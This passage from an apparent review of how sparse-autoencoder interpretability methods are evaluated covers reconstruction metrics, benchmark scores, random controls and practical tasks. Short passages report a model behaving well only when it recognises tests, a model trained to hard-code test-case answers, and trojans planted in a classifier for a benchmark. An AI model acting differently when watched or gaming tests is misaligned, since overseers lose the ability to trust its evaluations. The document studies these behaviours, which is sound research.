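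The team had just confirmed that Gated SAEs and another new design, TopK, had much better curves than standard SAEs. It then scored 100 latents by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference in how interpretable they were. It also ran 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs through an automatic system that describes a latent and then predicts its activations from the description. A Gated and a TopK SAE scored as well on this test as a standard SAE with a far larger reconstruction error. In earlier work, the team had tried and abandoned a different sparsity penalty that improved the curve but produced latents that were harder to interpret. Anthropic concluded that the metrics it optimised were "only proxies for interpretability". The evidence is fairly weak, because both checks test only whether a latent's activations follow a describable pattern.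 The team also suggested in the same update that the abandoned penalty might not have been as bad as it had seemed, and acknowledged that it was still hard to tell whether one SAE had found a better dictionary than another.

### How a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss

A small example shows how the loss can favour the wrong answer. Suppose a network has two features at right angles, and both are active with strength 1. An SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly in two ways:

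$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = 1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \sqrt{2}\begin{pmatrix}1/\sqrt{2}\\1/\sqrt{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The true dictionary uses two latents at strength 1, so its sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. The penalty for a dictionary with one merged direction is $\sqrt{2}\lambda$. The reconstructions are equally good, so the merged dictionary has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. It also has an L0 of 1 instead of 2, so it scores better on the curve of reconstruction against L0. The comparison assumes that every direction has length 1. SAE training often enforces this, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making directions longer and activations smaller.

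If the two features always occur together, one could reasonably call the pair a single feature, but the example is more troubling when each also occurs alone. An SAE with room for three latents can store both features and the merged direction, and use the merged one whenever both are active. This gives a lower loss than the true dictionary, however rarely the features coincide. If there is no spare room, the merged latent may displace something else. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that an SAE might leave out a rare third feature because the reduction in loss on a common combination outweighs the error on the few inputs that contain the rare feature. Someone who read the passages that activate the merged latent could still give it a sensible name.

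A larger dictionary may make this worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn those six features, but a larger one could learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and would need only one active latent per input instead of two.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with two pairs of features. When every input contained one feature from each pair, SAEs trained on the activations mostly learned the combinations, whatever the learning rate or the size of the penalty. When 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found the true features more often but still not reliably.

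Training does not necessarily find the dictionary with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features, for which the lowest possible loss can require merging features. None of the SAEs merged features, and none recovered the full dictionary. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the latent closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it (1 means the same direction). The merged-feature example therefore shows one way a wrong dictionary can score well, but it may not describe how most SAEs fail.

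### Designs without the penalty

Newer designs that fix the number of active latents have no penalty of this kind, but a low error still doesn't single out the right dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains a proof for the simplest possible data, in which every activation is a multiple of one direction $\mathbf{v}$. Take two latents that lean away from $\mathbf{v}$ by the same angle $\theta$ on opposite sides, where $\mathbf{u}$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$:

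$$\mathbf{d}_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_{+} + \mathbf{d}_{-} = 2\cos\theta\,\mathbf{v}$$

Adding equal amounts of the two latents cancels their components perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and reproduces $\mathbf{v}$ exactly. This works whenever the angle between each latent and $\mathbf{v}$ is less than 90 degrees, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero error, including some in which every latent is nearly perpendicular to the only direction in the data. A sparsity penalty would rule these out, because it is higher for the pair than for a single latent along $\mathbf{v}$, but it would also bring back the incentive to merge.

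The correct dictionary can have a higher error than a wrong one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 features, with 11 active on average and some tending to occur together or apart. They then compared a trained SAE with one they had built by hand from the true features, allowing each to use only five latents at a time. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88, so a researcher who chose the SAE with the lower error would have picked the wrong one. With too few latents to cover everything, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing pieces of related features into each latent.

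When two concepts seldom occur together, the mixing can give each latent a negative amount of the other concept. In an example from the paper, a latent for French poetry contains a little "minus Harry Potter". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the correct dictionary with a slightly low L0, and training moved it away from that dictionary.

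The trained SAE learned the features exactly when L0 matched the true value of 11. But nobody knows the true value for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the latents overlap least, and they find with this method that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues measured how much reconstruction and recovery can differ, using the artificial activations described earlier, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They tested four leading SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), giving each 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. In one version of the experiment, every feature was active equally often. In the other, the rates ranged from about one input in 16 to about one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models.

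With uneven rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. A reader could not have seen this difference from the reconstruction scores alone.

The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, which helps to explain the high scores. Explained variance counts a feature roughly in proportion to how often it is active. With the distribution of rates that the researchers used, the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for this share of all activity:

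$$\text{share} \approx 1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

The most common 9% of features therefore account for about 59% of the activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. Finding the rest would improve an SAE's score on its training objective very little. An SAE can miss these rarer features and still compress activations reasonably well, which is a problem for someone looking for a rare fault.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, so rarity can't explain those results. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These SAEs were rebuilding the activations from the wrong directions. The next section covers a related result, from SAEs for a real language model with directions fixed at random, alongside the benchmark scores.

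TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the equally common features, so the other designs did not fail for lack of information in the data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which allows exactly 20 active latents on every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, which they say leaves more room for alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation, and they doubt that the advantage carries over to language models, where TopK did no better than the other designs against controls with random parts.

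### What artificial data can establish

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with correlated features. The table gives the explained variance and the average match, which is the mean cosine similarity between each true feature and the latent most like it.

| Design | Explained variance (L0 of 20) | Average match (L0 of 20) | Explained variance (L0 of 100) | Average match (L0 of 100) |
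|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance with an average match of only 0.49, so a high score again doesn't guarantee a good match. But both measures rank the designs in almost the same order, which Korznikov and colleagues do not mention, so explained variance would have worked well for choosing between these four designs. In the experiment with uneven rates, the four scores were tied, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, the worse dictionary scored better. Whether explained variance ranks dictionaries correctly seems to depend on the data, and nobody knows which of these cases applies to a real network.

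Experiments like these can refute the claim that good reconstruction guarantees recovery, because one counterexample is enough, but they can't show what share of a language model's concepts an SAE finds. The 7% to 9% figure depends on how many features the researchers packed into 100 dimensions, how often each was active, and the assumption that activations are sums of directions. It may also depend on how one matches latents to features, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out about recovery percentages in general.

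Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make features harder to recover. Their results don't fully support this, because the three weaker designs recovered more features when the rates were uneven, which is more realistic.

### Google DeepMind's experience

The Gated SAE came from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team later regretted relying on the curve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team had hoped that SAEs would provide an interpretable version of any activation. It showed that the method still worked on very large models, and it found designs with a lower error at a given sparsity. But in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on SAEs, the team felt it had learned little about whether its hope was justified.

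The team did not know how to interpret an error that was lower than before but still above zero. An error of zero would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic. The team had no figure for how low the error needed to be, and no way to infer from it what people could do with an SAE. It now thinks it made significant tactical mistakes and would have progressed much faster by measuring success on proxy tasks, by which it means practical tasks on today's models. When it did try such tasks, it gave SAE research a lower priority because of the results.

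This is one team's hindsight, and there is no way to test whether working on tasks in 2024 would have been quicker. Some of the early work on reconstruction may also have been needed before SAEs were good enough to try on anything. Still, the team's own designs had done well on the measure it was criticising, which makes its account more credible than the same complaint from a rival.

### The case for measuring reconstruction

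One defence of the measure is that good reconstruction may be necessary even if it isn't enough. If an SAE reconstructs an activation badly, no latent represents the missing part, so a researcher can't learn about it from the dictionary. This is a good reason to demand low error from anyone who claims a complete account of a model's activations, but it applies less to narrower claims. A single steering direction reconstructs almost nothing, yet it can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result also limits the argument, because a researcher who insisted on low error at too low an L0 would reject the correct dictionary.

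Researchers can also compute reconstruction error for millions of activations without labels, human judges or a second language model. The measure is stable too. When Korznikov and colleagues trained the same SAEs from three random starting points, the explained variance changed by about 0.001 or less, while a score for how well single latents detect concepts varied by around 0.03. This stability makes reconstruction error useful for spotting a failed training run, or for checking that a faster way of training the same design has not made it worse.

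Explained variance also separated fully trained SAEs from the versions with random parts in all 30 comparisons, while two of the usual benchmark scores did so in only 21 and 20. This supports the measure less strongly than it may appear to, because it is partly another case of testing on the training objective. Training was restricted in what it could adjust in each random version, so one would expect that version to reconstruct less well, whether or not the unrestricted SAE had found the model's real features.

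## Standard benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders, and tests of those scores

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of eight measures for comparing SAEs, so that researchers don't have to rely on reconstruction error alone. Researchers can compute all eight for a new SAE within a few hours. Karvonen and colleagues applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight measures.

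A shared benchmark stops researchers from choosing the measure on which their own design looks best. It doesn't guarantee that the measures relate to anything useful, or that a meaningless SAE would score badly. Karvonen and colleagues consider most of their tasks relevant to practical problems, but acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of them. Their benchmark mainly ranks SAEs against one another, so a high rank doesn't show that an SAE is worth using.

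### How the main scores work

Automated interpretability replaces the human readers of earlier studies with language models. One model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a label for it. A second model, or the same one again, then sees the label and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score for $M$ passages as the share of correct predictions:

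$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_m = y_m\right]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if passage $m$ activates the latent and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction. If half the passages activate the latent, guessing scores 0.5.

The score depends on which passages the test includes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported significantly lower scores on random passages alone than on a mix of random and strongly activating ones, although SAE latents still beat the baselines. SAEBench uses both random passages and passages that activate the latent at different strengths.

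Sparse probing tests whether single latents match concepts chosen in advance, such as favourable reviews. It selects the latent whose average activation differs most between favourable and unfavourable reviews, then trains a probe on that latent alone. The score is the probe's accuracy. Researchers can also train the probe on two or five latents.

RAVEL tests whether an SAE separates facts about the same thing. The program learns which latent values to copy, copies them from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and puts the result back into the language model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score, called disentanglement, is the average of how often the target fact changes (cause) and how often the other facts stay the same (isolation).

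Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose researchers train a probe to recognise doctors from biographies in which all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman. The probe can succeed by detecting either profession or gender. The program then sets to zero the latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores:

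$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If removing the latents raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76 and $A_{\text{fair}}$ were 0.90, the score would be 0.06/0.20, or 0.3.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe, such as the one for nurses, and subtracts the other probes' average loss of accuracy from that probe's loss. If the nurse probe lost 9 percentage points of accuracy and the others lost 2 on average, the score would be 0.07.

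### Language models with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps by randomising the network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same for SAE scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions were the models before any training, and others had their trained weights replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model random input, using a new random vector for each token every time it appeared.

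A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained version had a clearer lead in the small models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

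A random network can score well because it still treats the same word in a similar way each time. A latent can then respond to one word wherever it occurs, and a language model can easily describe that. The description is correct, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has found anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also suggest that language consists of many concepts that each occur rarely, and that a random network may preserve or even amplify this structure. This would help explain why, in an earlier study of chess-playing models, SAEs did extract much more from trained networks than from random ones, since useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, don't necessarily occur rarely.

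Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones most latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. But a wide spread doesn't prove that a latent represents something abstract, because latents in the noise control had one too.

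Researchers still use automated interpretability as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) describes a language model with few active neurons. Its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width, which is good evidence that they are easier to describe. To show that the neurons represent what the model has learned, researchers would also need to compare them with those of the same sparse model before training.

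### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns when the latent should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
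- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations trigger each latent. The SAE learns only the thresholds for triggering them and the directions.

They reported that the controls came close to fully trained SAEs on all the usual scores. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the controls scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for probing with a single latent, 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing (RAVEL), and 0.79 and 0.85 for explained variance.

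These figures come from different controls, and no single control matched full training on every measure. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160, using the random starting values that worked best for each control.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
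| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Some of the gaps are also larger than they look. Guessing scores 0.5 in probing, so the best control achieved about 87% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{0.692 - 0.5}{0.721 - 0.5} \approx 0.87$$

That is still a lot for an SAE with random directions, but it's further from a tie than 0.69 against 0.72 suggests.

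Causal editing has a similar problem. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving the others, which averages 0.5. In tests on Llama 3 8B, one control seems not to have trained, since it explained none of the variance and its probe did no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. Scores were about as close in a later layer of Gemma. The close scores in these two cases mostly show that no version edited well, so the result from the earlier Gemma layer, where the fully trained SAE scored 0.72, is more informative.

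### What a partly random autoencoder can learn

One reply to these experiments is that the controls are only partly random and may have learned something real. Both decoder controls have encoders that are free to learn, so a latent can respond to the right passages even if its direction is random. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, not on its direction. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for these two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and its probing accuracy with one latent was 0.64.

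The soft-frozen decoder also leaves room for its directions to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any latent being able to reach a particular feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can get fairly close without reaching it. The limit of 0.8 allows it to combine its random starting direction $\mathbf{r}$ with any direction $\mathbf{u}$ at right angles to it:

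$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

In 2,304 dimensions, a random $\mathbf{r}$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can adjust $\mathbf{u}$ to give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The control could therefore learn a feature's direction about as well as the trained SAEs in Plascencia's experiments did.

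Results under tighter limits weaken this reply. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, a latent's similarity to a feature could reach only about 0.31, but the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. But the edits can change many latents at once, so latents that each contain a little of the feature might still be enough for the edits to work.

Another reply is that SAEs represent concepts with groups of latents, so testing one latent at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues answered that researchers usually label and steer latents individually. They also found that when probes could use five latents, the best controls were only 3.0% to 7.9% less accurate than fully trained SAEs. They described their findings as a criticism of evaluation rather than a rejection of SAEs, and recommended training the same three controls alongside any new design. This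 would be most useful if researchers matched the control to the score, because a control with frozen directions is a weak test of a score that ignores directions.

### How large a difference has to be

Researchers who use SAEBench to choose between two similar SAEs also need to know how much a score varies by chance. Chanin (2026), who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

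He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, which affects things such as which latents or examples the program samples. If the results have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between single runs on two equally good SAEs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, a difference has to exceed this threshold to be significant at the 5% level:

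$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR with ten latents removed, $s$ was 0.008, so the threshold is 0.031. Suppose an established SAE scores 0.174 and a new one scores 0.194. The gap of 0.02 is below the threshold, so the researcher has no good evidence that the new SAE is better, even on this score. Averaging three runs for each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.018, and the same gap would then just exceed it.

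The interpretability comparison by Korznikov and colleagues has the same problem. They ran it once, with 200 latents for each version, and got scores of 0.87 and 0.90. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the standard deviation was about 0.01, so noise alone could plausibly produce that 0.03 gap. The comparison therefore can't show whether full training helped a little or not at all.

A gap above the threshold shows that two particular SAEs differ on a score, but not that one design is better, because training the same design again produces a different SAE. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. On SCR with ten latents and on several other scores, a different variant won each of the three rounds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes (a newer version of sparse probing),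 and one was RAVEL disentanglement.

### Scores during training and against known features

Chanin then followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens, assuming that a good metric should rise as an SAE learns. TPP fell in all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR fell in two of the four even when the test removed ten latents, the number he treated as standard.

The assumption may not hold. In experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, training moved an SAE away from the correct dictionary when its L0 was too low, and an accurate measure of quality should fall then. A score that falls during training may therefore be flawed, but the fall doesn't prove it.

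His last test avoided this problem by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on them and checked whether the SAEs that better matched the true feature directions also had higher benchmark scores. The table combines the results of the three tests. The correlations are rank correlations, where 1 means the score puts the SAEs in the right order and 0 means its order is unrelated to the right one.

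| Score | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable difference | During training | Correlation with match to known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.2% | 0.004 | Rises | Not tested |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% | 0.035 | Rises | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.2% | 0.004 | Rises | Not testable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 0.016 | Rises | Not testable |
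| SCR, ten latents | 4.4% | 0.031 | Falls in two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
| TPP, ten latents | 39% | 0.039 | Rises | −0.03 |

Chanin recommended that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. At the standard setting, TPP's average score was 0.025, smaller than the smallest reliable difference, and the score was unrelated to how well an SAE matched the known features.

The case against SCR is less obvious, since its correlation of 0.65 is about as good as sparse probing's. But when Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher, so choosing the SAE with the highest SCR score would not select the correct dictionary. When the test removed 500 latents, the correlation fell to −0.64, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse. The correlation also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data, although three of the four correlations are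 weak evidence because each came from only five SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues had mostly reported SCR and TPP with 20 latents removed. That setting is no more reliable, because TPP still varied by 36% between runs and SCR still fell during training in the same two SAEs. SCR and TPP are also two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had come first. They still lead on the other three (absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing), but when Korznikov and colleagues tried four designs on artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst.

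The sae-probes score did best overall. It covers 113 datasets, compared with five for the original sparse probing score, and it chooses its probes' settings by testing them on held-out data. This explains why it is steadier, but Chanin checked only the original version against known features. The original also reached its ceiling too early. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting a single feature, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

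### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeated measurements of the same SAE give nearly the same result, and valid if it reflects the quality people want to know about. A benchmark that scored each SAE by the number of latents in its dictionary would give identical results in every run and clearly separate large SAEs from small ones, but it would not measure whether the latents match the model's concepts. Reconstruction error has a milder version of this problem. In Chanin's audit, it separated SAEs more clearly than any other kind of measure, but the experiments with known features show that an SAE can score well on it with the wrong dictionary.

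Chanin also tested a trained SAE after shuffling its decoder, so that each latent was active at the same times as before but had another latent's direction. Steering with these latents would add the wrong direction nearly every time. He compared the shuffled SAE with the original and with an SAE that had random weights and the same L0.

| Score | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
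| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the SAE's directions made no difference to three scores, including sae-probes, the best in the audit. Those scores can still be valid for someone who only wants to detect concepts, because the damaged SAE detects them as well as before, but they aren't valid evidence about the directions. SCR, which the audit rejects, fell sharply when the directions were wrong. TPP also fell, but by little more than its normal variation.

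An unreliable score is easier to repair than an invalid one. If a score is noisy but right on average, researchers can run it several times and take the mean. Averaging an invalid score makes the result more precise, but the score still measures the wrong thing.

The random SAE reaches a probing accuracy of 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5, without having found any real concepts. With thousands of random latents to choose from, the program can usually find a few that happen to correlate with the concept. The trained SAE's 0.881 is therefore better read as an improvement of 0.136 over random weights than as an improvement of 0.381 over guessing.

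Latents, like scores, can be unreliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, latents active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations stayed active 64.5% of the time when the SAE allowed 32 active latents, but only 49.7% of the time when it allowed 128. In the largest of these SAEs, raising the limit from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. Some of these latents may correctly track wording, and those should switch off when the wording changes. Even so, a researcher who names a latent after a meaning should check that it stays active when the text is paraphrased, and none of the six audited scores tests this directly.

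### Scores from human concept annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares latents with concepts that people had labelled in two collections of images. One contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of each part of the bird. The other contains everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each concept, a program looks for up to three latents that together are active on the images labelled with that concept and inactive on the rest. It allows several latents because an SAE may split one concept between them.

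A latent can match a label without representing the concept, for instance if it responds to a background that often appears with it. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain breast and with a spotted one. They called the resulting measure TAPAScore:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

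$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute, counting an inactive latent as 0 and an active one as 1. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed attribute. If the added attribute's latents always switched on and the removed attribute's latents always switched off, the score would be $1-(-1)=2$.

Both new measures were much lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures for vision models did not reliably separate these cases, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The new measures' results are encouraging, but an untrained SAE is an easy control. All six scores in Chanin's audit also fell for his random SAE. The partly trained controls of Korznikov and colleagues would be a harder test.

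The two measures sometimes disagreed. With TopK SAEs trained on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs trained on everyday scenes, a better match with the labels did not predict a higher TAPAScore. With a larger dictionary, the program has more latents to choose from, so it finds more that match a label by coincidence. Testing with the paired images reveals some of these coincidental matches.

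Human labels are closer to a known answer than a language model's judgement, but they record what people see in a picture rather than what the network represents. A latent for a concept that nobody labelled can't raise either score, even if the network relies on it. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can only be as good as the annotations. They tested only vision models, and paired examples may be harder to make for text, where changing one concept often changes much of the passage.

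## Evaluation by practical tasks

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper said he values interpretability mainly for finding and fixing bugs. He accepted that basic discoveries about networks can prove useful later, but thought it was hard to tell whether they had any value until somebody applied them.

### Casper's three types of task

One type of task is to predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, searched for ordinary pictures that fool an image classifier when pasted into a photograph. They found that pasting a cat into a photograph of a photocopier can make the classifier label the photocopier as a printer. Test photographs of photocopiers are unlikely to include cats, but anyone can check the prediction by making such a picture.

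Another type of practical task is to guide edits to the network. Google DeepMind gives an example from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour before releasing it and found a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The edit was useful because it partly restored a test that had stopped working. It is difficult to check that such edits remove the awareness and don't cause the misbehaviour as a side effect.

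The remaining type of task is to replace the network, or part of it, with something simpler. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 2B that another team had trained to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree. Someone who worked out the tree could replace two billion parameters with a few lines of code. To test an interpretability method this way, researchers would check whether the code and the model agree on new cases. They would also need to compare the code with a tree fitted to the model's answers without looking inside the model.

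Casper argued that these three types cover everything, because one can work with a network's inputs, work with the network itself, or get rid of it. That covers what people can do to a network, but they can also use interpretations without doing anything to the network or its inputs. A doctor might use a saliency map to decide whether to overrule a diagnosis. A biologist might study a network trained on DNA to learn about cells, and what she learned would be useful even if nobody ran the network again. Casper himself mentioned to Filan that interpretability could help establish legal accountability.

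Some of these uses fit the list if one reads it broadly. For example, one can find out whether a bank's model turned down an applicant because of her age by predicting what it would have answered if she had been younger. The biologist's discovery doesn't fit, because it is about cells rather than the model. The types also overlap, since an engineer often has to find out what triggers a fault before removing it. It is therefore safer to treat the list as three common uses than as a complete classification.

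### What makes a task a good test

An experiment can involve a useful task and still be a poor test. Researchers should choose the target before they run the method. Otherwise they can search its output for anything interesting and claim it was the target.

In a practical test of an interpretability tool, the tester should know the right answer but the user should not. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the test cases. An SAE showed active latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. This looks like a success to a reader who knows about the cheating, but AI agents that did not know about it asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. A tester who judged only whether the latents were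 relevant would have overestimated how much they help.

Researchers should also give competing methods the same resources, such as time, computing power and access to the network. A method that scores higher with ten times as much computing power may not be better.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adds a rule for choosing the task. Researchers should ask whether success would make them believe they had made progress towards the real goal, which the team calls the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task. One can state this rule in terms of probability. Let $U$ mean that a method is useful for the real goal and $S$ that it succeeds on the task:

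$$\frac{P(U\mid S)}{P(\text{not }U\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid U)}{P(S\mid \text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers give a new method a 20% chance of being useful, and that useful methods succeed on the task 80% of the time. If useless methods succeed 20% of the time, a success raises the new method's chance of being useful to 50%. If useless methods succeed 70% of the time, a success raises it only to 22%, so the task is hardly worth running.

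A task can also become less informative as researchers optimise for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but miss any model that lies more carefully.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Casper and colleagues built a benchmark around trojans. A trojan is a fault that someone plants in a network by training the network to give a particular wrong answer whenever a chosen trigger appears. The trigger may be absent from every dataset the user has, so studying the network's mistakes on those datasets won't reveal the trojan. Casper told Filan that trojans also resemble a more worrying kind of failure, in which an AI system behaves well in all normal tests but badly in rare circumstances.

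The researchers planted 12 trojans in a standard classifier by training it further on photographs, a few of which they had altered or relabelled. The classifier's accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
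| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

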